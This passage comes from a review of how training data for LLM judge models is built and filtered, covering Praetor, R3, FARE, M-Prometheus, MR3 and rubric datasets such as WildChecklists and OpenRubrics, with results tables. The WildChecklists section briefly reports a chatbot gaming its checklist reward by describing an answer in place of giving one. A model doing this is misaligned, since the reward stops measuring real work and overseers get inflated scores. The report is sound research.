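One user asked for a Java program that limits how many bytes it reads, to save network resources. The criteria were whether the program limits the bytes as requested (level 1), whether the code runs correctly (level 2) and whether it is easy to read (level 3). If the judge follows the levels, a well-formatted answer can't beat one that does what the user asked. The levels aren't numerical weights, and the scores don't have separate descriptions. The three levels didn't apply to prompts with unsafe requests.

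Qwen2.5-72B rated how well the criteria fitted the prompt, and GLM-4-Air rewrote those that fitted badly. GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5 each wrote a reference answer, and the one Qwen rated higher went into the dataset.

The same two models then judged every answer independently, and the team dropped any example where the two scores differed. Qwen also checked that each critique matched its score, so that a harsh critique didn't come with a 5. The team kept one of the two critiques at random and balanced the verdicts.

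As with the filters in earlier datasets, shared errors remain and difficult cases are probably removed. Both models also wrote some of the answers they judged, so their judgements could favour their own style.

This produced 947,176 judging examples, of which 224,628 were single answers and 722,548 were pairs. Each pair appears to be included twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so there are probably closer to 361,000 different pairs. The team added 300,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general skills.

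Half the training examples, chosen at random, included the criteria, and half included the reference answer. When the criteria were missing, the judge had to write its own before judging. This extends JudgeLM's reference drop to criteria and lets one judge serve users with or without a rubric.

Human reviewers rated 100 samples of each part of the data on a scale of 1 to 3. The average ratings were 2.68 for the prompts, 2.73 for the criteria, 2.76 for the critiques and verdicts, and 2.81 for the reference answers. These averages show that most of the data looked good, but not how many verdicts were wrong. GLIDER's audit is more informative because it checked whether each score was the best choice.

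### What Praetor's data contributed

The team retrained the judge several times, changing one part of the data each time. The figures are averages over the pointwise and pairwise tests.

| Training data | Correlation of scores | Same verdict in both orders | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.76 | 82.2% | 65.7% |
| Same amount, unfiltered | 0.70 | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| One list of criteria per task type | 0.73 | 80.5% | 63.4% |
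| No ordinary instructions | 0.72 | 80.3% | 63.5% |
| No swapped pairs | 0.75 | 74.1% | 60.7% |

Prompt-specific criteria added 2.3 points on pairs compared with the "one list" version, about as much as the ordinary instructions added. Part of that difference could come from a mismatch in the "one list" data, if its critiques still followed the prompt-specific criteria. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary instructions barely affected CompassJudger-2's judging, so the value of these instructions seems to depend on the rest of the data.

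Filtering affected scores more than any other change did. The experiment removed all the filters at once, so it can't show whether the agreement rule, the checks by Qwen or the balancing accounted for most of the effect.

For pairs, the cheapest step had the largest effect. Swapping the answers needs no new verdicts, and without it the judge lost five points.

Position bias also explains much of Praetor's gain over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from. Training mainly made its verdicts more stable when the order of the two answers was swapped. Before training, the model gave the same verdict in both orders on 63.5% of pairs and was correct in both on 50.9%, so about 80% of its stable verdicts were right. After training, 82.2% of verdicts were stable, and the share of those that were right was still about 80%. The newly stable verdicts probably include harder pairs, so keeping the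 same accuracy is also an improvement.

The improvement carried over to outside tests. Accuracy in both orders rose by 24 points on Praetor's own pairs and by almost as much on JudgeBench, from 25.6% to 49.1%. On FLASK, the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. Praetor also stayed accurate on scales of 3, 7 and 10 points, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86. The four judges from 2023 had a much worse record. Praetor's results suggest that Huang and colleagues were too pessimistic about training data, provided that the data vary in format as well as subject.

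### What the teams released

Most of these projects offer the judge more readily than the examples behind it.

| Judge | What its developers announced |
|---|---|
| EasyJudge | Code, with no mention of the training data |
| Themis (Alibaba) | Training data, test sets and weights |
| GLIDER | Weights only |
| CompassJudger-1 | Code, weights and a test set |
| CompassJudger-2 | A code repository, with no mention of the training data |
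| Salesforce judges | A repository, with no description of its contents |
| Praetor | The model and "related resources", without a list |

The Salesforce team ran the 2024 Themis judge itself, so its weights are available. The team copied published results for FLAMe, which suggests that it couldn't get that model's weights. This doesn't show whether either judge's training data are public.

Outsiders could rebuild part of the CompassJudger-1 collection, because Cao and colleagues name their public sources and the model they used to replace the old verdicts. But outsiders couldn't recover the laboratory's own judging data, which supplied about 20,000 of the final entries. For GLIDER, someone could use the published prompts and lists of subjects to generate similar data with Llama, but couldn't recover the examples that the team checked.

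## 2025: reasoning traces and answers that can be checked

Most verdicts in the collections described so far are opinions, either a person's or a teacher model's. In 2025, more teams built training data from questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They could label a solution right or wrong by comparing its result with the known answer, so the label didn't depend on a teacher's preferences.

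Labels can also be used to filter explanations. The Auto-J and CompassJudger-2 teams kept a judgment only if its verdict matched the label. Some teams applied the same filter to reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

Mathematics problems, programs with tests, multiple-choice questions and calls to software tools have known answers, but the tone of a condolence letter does not.

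### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) used the same idea to build a test for judges. It turned difficult datasets with known answers into pairs of one right and one wrong answer. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), the questions come from the benchmarks LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, and the test has 350 pairs written by GPT models and 270 by Claude models. Both answers in a pair have a similar style, so a judge has to find the mistake.

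As in Auto-J's test, a judge gets credit only if it picks the better answer in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% and always choosing the first answer scores zero. In 2024 many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports scores of 59% to 64% for reward models. These models score each answer separately, so order has no effect and guessing would score 50%.

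### R3: from 4 million examples to 14,000

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to build a judge that accepts any rubric and can score one answer, compare two, or return true or false. They began with over 4 million examples of chat, reasoning and classification from 45 public sources, including the Feedback Collection, the Preference Collection and UltraFeedback. Running their teacher, the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on the whole pool would have cost too much, so they first cut it to 20,000 examples.

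They set a quota for each source by hand. Within a source, a model turned each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that puts prompts with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm sorted the vectors into groups. The team took a quarter of each group's sample from the prompts nearest the centre. It picked the rest one by one, each time choosing the prompt x with the highest value of

MMR(x) = λ·sim(x, c) − (1 − λ)·max sim(x, s)

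Here c is the centre of the group, s runs over the prompts already picked, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and λ is 0.5. The first term favours typical prompts, and the second penalizes near-copies of prompts already in the sample.

Many sources had no rubric. For tasks that scored an answer from 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the five score descriptions unless the source already had them. Pairwise and true/false examples received a stock rubric in one of three wordings, such as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2." The stock rubric doesn't specify which quality to judge, although the task description sometimes does, for instance by asking about factual accuracy. Pairwise and true/false examples make up about 84% of the 14,000-example set, so about 2,200 examples have score descriptions.

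DeepSeek-R1 then judged all 20,000 examples, writing a trace, a short explanation and a verdict each time. In one example, an answer states that there are 30 prime numbers between 1 and 100. DeepSeek-R1 notes in its trace that there are 25 and gives the answer a 1, the rubric's score for conclusions that are entirely false.

The team dropped every example where the teacher's verdict differed from the recorded label, leaving 13,772. To make a smaller, harder set of 3,949, it also dropped the examples that Qwen3-4B, a small model, judged correctly in all five attempts without reasoning.

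The first filter treats every recorded label as the truth, but many of these labels aren't checkable. The published make-up of the data before and after filtering gives a rough idea of how often DeepSeek-R1 agreed with each source:

| Source | What the label records | Examples kept, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Step-DPO | Correctness of mathematics | 96% |
| AceCodePair | Correctness of code | 92% |
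| Preference Collection | Order of two intended scores | 48% |
| Feedback Collection | Intended score, 1 to 5 | 48% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's score | 41% |

The published shares are rounded, so these estimates could be off by several points. Matching a five-point score exactly is harder than choosing between two answers, which explains part of the gap. It doesn't explain the result on the Preference Collection, where random guessing would match half the labels. Wrong intended scores may be one cause. R3's prompt also leaves out the reference answer that those examples normally include, and the conversion may have lost other information.

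Five of the co-authors rated a sample of traces from the smallest set on a scale of 1 to 3. The traces averaged 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logic.

### What the small set achieved

In the R3 paper, training on these examples brought large gains. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs, it raised Qwen3-8B from 82.7% to 88.8%. Most of the gain disappears in a later paper from much of the same team. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, tested the untrained models again and got higher scores:

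| Base model | Untrained, R3 paper | Untrained, MR3 paper | After R3 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.7% | 89.7% | 91.0% |

The trained judges scored the same in both papers. The later paper's prompt lists the qualities to compare in order of importance, which may be why the untrained models did better there. If so, a better prompt improved the two smaller models about as much as training did. Training improved an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, by more (from 74.1% to 85.2%), but the later paper doesn't retest it.

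Training also made the judges less accurate at checking whether news summaries were faithful to the article. Accuracy fell for all three Qwen3 models, from 75.9% to 66.7% for the smallest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.4% on this test, so the judges may have learned this weakness from it.

To see which choices mattered, the team retrained Qwen3-14B with parts of the recipe changed. The scores are for RM-Bench, where the two answers in each pair differ in subtle ways.

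| Training data | RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| 14,000 examples | 83.5% |
| 14,000, sampled at random | 77.0% |
| 14,000, without rubrics | 76.3% |
| 14,000, without reasoning traces | 71.2% |
| 4,000 hardest examples | 84.2% |

The judge did worse than with no training when its training examples were randomly sampled, lacked rubrics or lacked reasoning traces. Removing 10,000 easy examples didn't hurt this model, though Qwen2.5-7B did better with the full set. The team doesn't explain why a version trained on 7,000 examples scored only 75.6%, well below the version trained on 4,000.

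The team also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. The resulting model scored 83.8%, compared with 83.5% for supervised fine-tuning, and training took about 112 hours of processor time instead of 8.

### FARE: 2.5 million examples for five tasks

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, went in the opposite direction. They work at Salesforce, whose earlier judges had also learned from pooled datasets, and they thought recent projects had put too much effort into training methods and too little into data. Their judges, called FARE, perform five tasks:

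- choosing the better of two answers
- finding the first wrong step in a solution
- checking an answer against a reference
- checking an answer without a reference
- scoring a single answer

About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets, mostly from 2024 or later. As it had for the earlier Salesforce judges, the team wrote one rubric by hand for each source. One source, SWERank, matches reports of software problems with pieces of code. Under its rubric, a function counts as a match if it needs changing to address the problem, even if that change wouldn't solve the problem completely. The paper lists 24 sources, so a few dozen rubrics probably cover the whole collection.

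The existing data had few examples of checking answers and too little difficult reasoning. The team made about 1.1 million more in two ways.

Error injection starts from a correct answer and breaks it. Suppose the correct call to a weather service is `forecast(city="Oslo", days=3)`. A script can replace the 3 with "three", add an argument that the service doesn't accept, or delete a bracket. The original and the broken version form a pair, and each can also serve as a true/false example. The labels are reliable because the script introduces a known error, but the judge trains only on errors that somebody thought to list.

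The other method, generate-then-grade, starts from a question with a known answer. Twelve models from six families wrote up to 20 answers per question, and the team graded each one against the known answer. The mistakes in the wrong answers are real, unlike those GPT-4 made on purpose for the Feedback Collection. However, a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

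### The training loop

The examples have correct verdicts but mostly no critiques. Instead of copying critiques from a teacher, FARE learns from its own successful attempts:

1. The current judge receives a batch of new examples (50,000 for the smaller judge and 250,000 for the larger) and writes four judgments of each.
2. The team compares the verdicts with the labels, keeps one correct judgment at random, and drops any example with no correct judgment.
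3. It removes the critique from 40% or 60% of the judgments it kept, depending on the judge, so that the judge also learns to answer without one.
4. It fine-tunes the judge on the result, easiest examples first, and repeats the process with the next batch.

This method, called rejection sampling, needs no teacher model, and the judge learns from text in its own style. But the filter is weak when the judge compares two answers, because a judge that guesses at random will be right at least once in four attempts with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Many pairs that the judge can't judge reliably will therefore stay in the data, along with a critique that justifies a lucky guess.

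Critiques didn't always help the finished judge either. On JudgeBench, the eight-billion-parameter FARE scored 55.7% with a critique and 60.0% without one. The 20-billion-parameter version did slightly better with its usual reasoning and critique (64.3%) than without them (62.0%).

### How much the data added

The larger judge started from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table compares the two with GPT-5, the strongest model in the paper.

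| Test | What the judge does | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Chooses between hard answers | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | The same, with more kinds of reasoning | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| RM-Bench | Chooses between subtly different answers | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | Chooses the right way to use a tool | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench | Finds the first wrong step | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

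Training on 2.5 million examples raised the JudgeBench score by 4.9 points, or 17 of the 350 pairs, which closed about a fifth of the gap to GPT-5. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The team ran gpt-oss-20B on its low reasoning setting, and a higher setting might have raised its score without any training.

The choice of base model affected JudgeBench scores at least as much. Without any training as a judge, gpt-oss-120B scored 70.3%, ahead of FARE-20B, and gpt-oss-20B almost matched the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 (60.0%), which Whitehouse and colleagues had trained as a judge.

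The data helped more with tasks that chat models are rarely trained on. FARE-20B gained 10.5 points at finding wrong steps and nearly matched GPT-5. It gained 15.4 points on When2Call, but its training data included pairs from that project, so part of the gain may come from training on the same format.

Training also made the verdicts more stable. Averaged over five tests, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 77.8% to 82.9% for the larger judge and from 72.6% to 82.3% for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues found that this share rose steadily during training.

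The gain was also larger when the judge's task was to pick the best of ten attempts at a mathematics problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved 24.7% of a set of problems on its own, 29.8% when gpt-oss-20B picked among its attempts, and 49.9% when FARE-20B did. A perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. FARE's training data include problems from the same benchmark, MATH, although the team removed overlapping text.

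Scoring open-ended answers benefited less. FARE-20B's scores correlated with human scores at 0.649 on FLASK and 0.616 on BiGGen Bench, only slightly higher than those of the much smaller GLIDER. Single-score tasks make up the smallest part of FARE's data, and such tasks rarely have known answers.

### M-Prometheus: new data in five languages

Nearly all these examples are in English, and judges tend to do worse in other languages. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the Prometheus data to French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They kept the 1,000 English rubrics and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new prompts and answers directly in each language. Half the prompts have a reference answer in the same language. The critiques, like the rubrics, are in English.

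Each language has 10,000 scored answers and 10,000 pairs. The labels are intended scores, as in the original, and nobody checked them against known answers. The team chose its pairs more carefully, with only one in five having intended scores a single point apart, compared with two in five in the Preference Collection. The team also added 80,000 translations between English and eight other languages, which have intended scores too.

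To find out which additional data helped, the team added different data to the English Prometheus 2 data and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture. MM-Eval has pairs in 18 languages, mostly written by native speakers. M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench. The last column shows the correlation with human rankings of translated book excerpts.

| Data added to the English data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Book translation |
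|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.284 |
| Translated into three languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.222 |
| Written in three languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.316 |
| Written in five languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.337 |
| Scored translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.422 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that data written directly in a language works better than data translated into it. This holds for two of the three tests, but Claude wrote the untranslated data and GPT-4 wrote the text that the team translated, so the comparison is also between the two models. The scored translations helped most, mainly by teaching the judge to notice answers that mix languages.

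The final 14-billion-parameter judge scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, up from 68.2% before training and ahead of GPT-4o at 71.9%. On M-RewardBench, its score fell slightly, from 80.8% to 79.5%. Newer general models soon caught up. In the MR3 paper, Qwen3-4B scored 80.1% on MM-Eval without further training as a judge.

### MR3: 72 languages, unevenly covered

Anugraha and colleagues applied the R3 method to a pool of over 3 million examples. In half of the final 100,000 examples, the task is to judge whether a text is safe. The rest cover human preferences, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. GPT-4.1 wrote the missing rubrics in English and then translated them. The data therefore include rubrics in the language of the prompt, which M-Prometheus lacks.

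The teacher, gpt-oss-120B, judged each example three ways: with English instructions and reasoning, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the prompt's language. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. It then removed those that the smaller gpt-oss-20B got right every time, and favoured difficult examples when it cut the remaining 441,199 to 100,000.

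The three matching versions allow a fair comparison across languages. But the filter also removes examples that the teacher can judge only in English, and those may be the ones where a judge most needs help.

The data covers 72 languages, but the 26 with the most resources account for about 95% of the examples. Another 22 languages, including Klingon, have only 34 examples in total.

The gains are modest, but they are measured against the stronger baselines. On M-RewardBench, training raised Qwen3-4B from 84.5% to 87.6% and Qwen3-14B from 88.5% to 89.2%, just above the much larger teacher's 89.1%. The 14-billion-parameter judge improved far more at detecting toxic text in 27 languages, where its F1 score rose from 78.4 to 90.2. This is probably because a large share of the training data concerns safety.

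English remained the best language for instructions and reasoning, but training helped most when models reasoned in the prompt's language. Trained models reasoning in that language were more accurate than untrained models reasoning in English. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the trained model's reasoning in the prompt's language 2.78 out of 3 for factual correctness, compared with 2.06 for the untrained model's. They rated the translation quality of the rubrics 2.72.

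### A small filtered set or a large pool

No team has trained the same model on both kinds of data. R3's eight-billion-parameter judge beat FARE's on RM-Bench, 81.4% to 79.2%, but R3 reports 72.4% for the untrained Qwen3-8B, while FARE reports 79.9%. Differences in set-up account for that 7.5-point gap, which is larger than the 2.2-point gap between the judges.

A small training set seems to be enough when the base model can already do the task. R3's 4,000 hard examples worked as well as 14,000 for most of the Qwen3 models, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that they could drop over three-quarters of their data. But the examples have to be chosen well, since training on 14,000 sampled at random hurt performance.

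A large pool makes more sense for tasks that the base model does badly, such as finding wrong steps. Even for these tasks, a small addition can help a lot. FARE's training improved its judging of software tests by 11.7 points, and training on 15,000 more pairs about code added another 10.5. Xu and colleagues didn't train a judge on a small filtered sample of their 2.5 million examples, so they can't say how many FARE needed.

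Neither approach produced many detailed rubrics. Anyone who wants a judge to apply unfamiliar criteria will get little practice material from FARE's few dozen rubrics or R3's stock sentences. The small sets are at least easy to inspect and extend, because their developers released them:

| Project | What its developers announced |
|---|---|
| R3 | Models, training data and code |
| MR3 | Models, training data and code |
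| M-Prometheus | Models, training data and code |
| FARE | Open-source judges, with a list of data sources but no release of the training data |
| JudgeBench | Test data and code |

Outsiders could collect most of FARE's sources. They would still have to write the rubrics, since the paper prints only one as a sample, and regenerate the million synthetic examples.

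## 2025 to early 2026: a separate rubric for every prompt

Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer to check against. In 2025, several teams tried using yes/no criteria written for each prompt instead. A criterion such as "Does the answer say when to see a doctor?" is easier to check than the overall quality of medical advice.

Most of the teams wanted a reward for training chatbots and didn't train a judge. Gunjal and colleagues treat a reward for matching a known answer as a rubric with one criterion, and they use longer rubrics to extend the same training to open-ended questions. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues argue that AI feedback works best as a detailed checklist for each prompt. Other developers later reused some of the rubrics to train judges.

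### SedarEval's scoring and deduction points

In *SedarEval*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticized existing judges for using a shared rubric across questions, even though what matters most differs between questions in the same category. They made the same criticism of Prometheus 2, whose training data uses each rubric for 20 prompts.

The dataset has 1,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming, logic and obscure facts. Five people wrote the questions and kept only those that all five approved. Five models then answered each question, and the team dropped questions on which the models did equally well or equally badly. Three people discussed each remaining question and wrote its rubric together.

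A rubric lists what earns points, what loses points and background knowledge that a grader might lack. For a logic puzzle about a theft, a response might earn three points for naming the thief and two for ruling out the other suspects, and lose one for inventing a clue. Scores run from 0 to 5.

The team also trained a judge. The team's annotators had scored answers without giving reasons, so GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the team kept only the examples where GPT-4's score matched the human one. The table shows how often a judge's score exactly matched the human score, and how closely the two correlated, as the team added parts to the judge's input.

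| Judge's input | Same score as people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the parts below | 63.6% | 0.733 |
| Rubric added | 70.6% | 0.843 |
| Reference answer also added | 71.7% | 0.848 |
| Scored examples also added | 72.8% | 0.867 |

In SedarEval, the rubric accounts for most of the gain. For Prometheus, the reference answer had mattered most on the team's own test. The results probably differ because a SedarEval rubric already states much of what a right answer contains, so a reference answer adds little.

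Fan and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people more often than GPT-4 does. But on questions left out of its training, the judge matched the human score 59.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4.

They also name two limits of the format. A question with several right answers needs several rubrics, and people who disagree about what makes a good poem need to write their own. The rubrics were also expensive to produce because three people had to agree on each one. The larger datasets that followed used language models to write their rubrics.

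### Rubrics as Rewards: criteria from a reference answer

A prompt alone doesn't specify what a good answer contains, so Gunjal and colleagues also gave the model writing the rubric a reference answer, as a substitute for an expert. They took questions and reference answers from existing collections, then used GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) to write the rubrics, giving each criterion one of the four labels from essential to pitfall.

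RaR-Medicine has 20,166 questions, half of them about diagnosis, and RaR-Science has 20,625. The average rubric has about 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum of seven that the team asked for. In both datasets, roughly 30% of the criteria are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 14% pitfalls.

The team trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with different rewards to measure what the reference answer adds. They used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others.

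| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics led to scores about four points higher when the model had a reference answer. The choice of model mattered less. Without a reference answer, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and even a seven-billion-parameter model's rubrics led to 31.9%. The team gives no margin of error for these scores, so the one-point lead over the physicians' rubrics may be chance.

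The labels themselves contributed little. In another set of runs, training with every criterion and label scored 37.2%, and removing the labels raised the score to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The team suggests that models are poor at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain, so the pitfalls they write rarely apply.

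In one experiment, the team took physician-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts and made a worse version of each. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions. Every judge scored the approved answer higher more often when given the rubric, and the smaller judges improved most.

Two published examples show that the data needs checking before anyone reuses it. One is a science question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", but the rubric repeats it and requires answers to explain what immulcifiers do. The reference answer only says, in one sentence, that ethanol dissolves more, so most of the seven criteria must have come from the rubric writer's own knowledge.

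The medical example has a different fault. According to the paper, pitfalls describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so an answer earns points by meeting them. But the pitfall in this example is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" of the patient's condition. A judge that takes this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

### WildChecklists: criteria from flawed answers

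*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from the ways answers can fail. It uses 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answered each prompt. Qwen2.5-72B read the answers, listed the ways an answer to that prompt could fail, and turned these into yes/no questions weighted from 0 to 100.

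The team compared these checklists with simpler ones that the same model wrote from the prompt alone. The figures below come from a manual check of 50 prompts and from GPT-4o's ratings of 500.

| Quality of the checklist | People: prompt alone | People: with answers | GPT-4o: prompt alone | GPT-4o: with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item checks one thing | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Items are objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
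| Items follow from the prompt | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Checklist is comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Preferred overall | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |

Both checks favour the checklists written with sample answers in view. They disagree about whether those checklists cover more.

Training with the checklists also made a chatbot better at following detailed instructions. On FollowBench, the share of cases in which it met all the constraints rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, compared with 72.8% after training with checklists made from the prompt alone. On InFoBench, a similar test, the two kinds of checklist gave almost the same result.

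Early in the project, the chatbot learned to exploit the checklists by describing the answer it would give instead of giving it. In response, the team added one global criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It requires an answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a fitting style.

Qwen2.5-72B applied the checklists by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 on every criterion 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. For criteria that code can check exactly, such as whether a word appears, the model also wrote a short program, and the program's result counted for half of the score on that criterion. In one example, the prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The program that checked for Spanish gave full marks to a jumble of several languages, while the model gave it zero.

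Without a checklist, the same judge gave the jumble 100, the same score as the correct translation. On RewardBench, checklists picked the better answer in 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 98.1% and 93.0% for Skywork-27B, a specialized reward model. Yet the chatbot got worse at FollowBench when the team trained it with Skywork-27B. A rubric can therefore be useful for training a chatbot without giving the most accurate verdicts, so reward data reused for judges needs to be tested again for that purpose.

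### OpenRubrics: criteria from a preferred and a rejected answer

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) aimed to train judges. They started from pairs of answers with a known preference and asked what made one answer better. Some pairs came from existing datasets such as UltraFeedback, where they took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. For science and medicine, open models wrote new answers and two reward models ranked them. Many of the preferences therefore come from models rather than people.

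GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics in three steps:

1. It lists the explicit demands in the prompt, such as a length limit. These become hard rules.
2. It compares the preferred answer with the rejected one and notes specific differences.
3. It turns each difference into a general principle that could apply to any topic.

Under the instructions, a criterion is invalid if it contains names, numbers or facts about the topic. In practice, this applies mainly to the principles, because hard rules often repeat the subject of the prompt.

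A model was then given the rubric and judged each pair, and the team kept the example only if the verdict matched the known preference. Like Auto-J's filter, this checks only the verdict, so a useless rubric can pass if the judge would have picked the right answer without it. Later benchmarks such as RubricBench test the criteria themselves.

The team trained two models on the result, together called Rubric-RM. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses that rubric to compare two answers. In one test case, a user wants a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric has three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, such as using original expressions. One answer is a single paragraph, and the other is longer and contains a stray quiz question. Two other judges chose the longer answer for its detail, and one wrote that both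 answers met the length limit. Rubric-RM checked the limit first and chose the shorter answer.

The gains follow the same pattern across the tests. The table compares the eight-billion-parameter Rubric-RM with its base model, Qwen3-8B. Both models wrote a rubric before judging.

| Test | What separates the answers | Qwen3-8B | Rubric-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | Exact instructions | 8.1 | 34.4 |
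| RewardBench 2, Focus | Staying on the topic | 44.0 | 82.2 |
| PPE-IFEval | Exact instructions | 57.0 | 67.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | Human preference | 60.8 | 67.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Subtle errors | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Average of ten tests | | 57.7 | 70.1 |

Training helped most when an answer broke a stated rule or went off topic, and barely helped with subtle errors in chat. One would expect this from rubrics that list the prompt's requirements but contain no facts about its subject.

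Rubric-RM took 131 seconds to judge 100 pairs of answers, compared with 171 to 382 seconds for judges that write long reasoning traces. A developer can also store a rubric and reuse it for other answers to the same prompt. Rubric-RM only compares answers, and Liu and colleagues leave scoring single answers to future work.

### One prompt through both methods

The example from RaR-Medicine shows how much the choice of method matters. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

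For the contrastive method, suppose the preferred answer matches the reference answer, and the rejected answer tells the staff to give all 780 mEq at once, without showing the calculation or mentioning any risk. The left-hand rubric in the table contains shortened versions of three of the seven published criteria. The right-hand rubric is invented and follows the *OpenRubrics* instructions.

| Subject | From the reference answer | From the contrast |
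|---|---|---|
| Dose | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (essential) | States how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours (hard rule) |
| Calculation | Uses the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 (essential) | Shows the steps behind a numerical result (principle) |
| Caution | Explains why staff should correct only part of the problem at first (important) | Discusses the risks of a recommended action (principle) |

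A third answer might show its calculation, mention the risks and still recommend 780 mEq at once. It fails the dose criterion on the left, which a judge with no medical knowledge can check by comparing two numbers. It meets all three criteria on the right, so a judge using those would need medical knowledge to recognize that the dose is dangerous.

The left-hand rubric is only as good as its reference answer. If 150 mEq is wrong, the judge will mark down every correct answer. It will also mark down a doctor who reaches a safe dose by another formula. The right-hand rubric avoids both errors. A model wrote its principles for a single prompt, but they would fit thousands of others, which makes them more like Auto-J's scenario criteria than the criteria on the left.

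A judge trained on rubrics that contain specific facts probably learns to compare answers with those facts. Training on rubrics that state general standards gives it practice in applying them, which relies more on the judge's own knowledge. A developer who wants a judge with both skills needs both kinds of data.

### RubricHub: reference answers, several writers and harder criteria

*RubricHub* (2026), from a team led by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, combines a reference answer with a later comparison between answers. Its roughly 110,000 prompts come from existing collections, including RaR-Science and WildChat. Medicine and science make up 27% each, instruction following 21%, writing 16% and chat the remaining 9%. *RubricHub* describes three steps:

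1. A model receives the prompt, a reference answer and a list of rules for good rubrics, and writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights. Each criterion has to check one thing. The instructions forbid "generic, reusable criteria", the opposite of what *OpenRubrics* asks for.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this independently, since each has its own blind spots. A model then merges their lists. It combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and keeps the higher weight.
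3. A model compares two answers that scored very well on the merged rubric and writes stricter criteria. Ideally, the better answer meets them and the other one doesn't.

The third step makes the criteria harder. If every strong answer gets full marks, the scores can't show which is best, and a chatbot in training has nothing left to learn from them. Under the harder criteria, answers from Qwen3-235B, a strong open model at the time, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1.

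The rubrics in medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria. The published example for instruction following has only four. Three are rules that a program can check, such as using no commas, and the fourth asks whether the response addresses the question.

The team compared the method with its predecessor by keeping the Rubrics as Rewards questions and rewriting the rubrics. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the medical questions with the original rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and training with the new ones raised that to 62.1. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, the score rose from 76.7 to 82.5.

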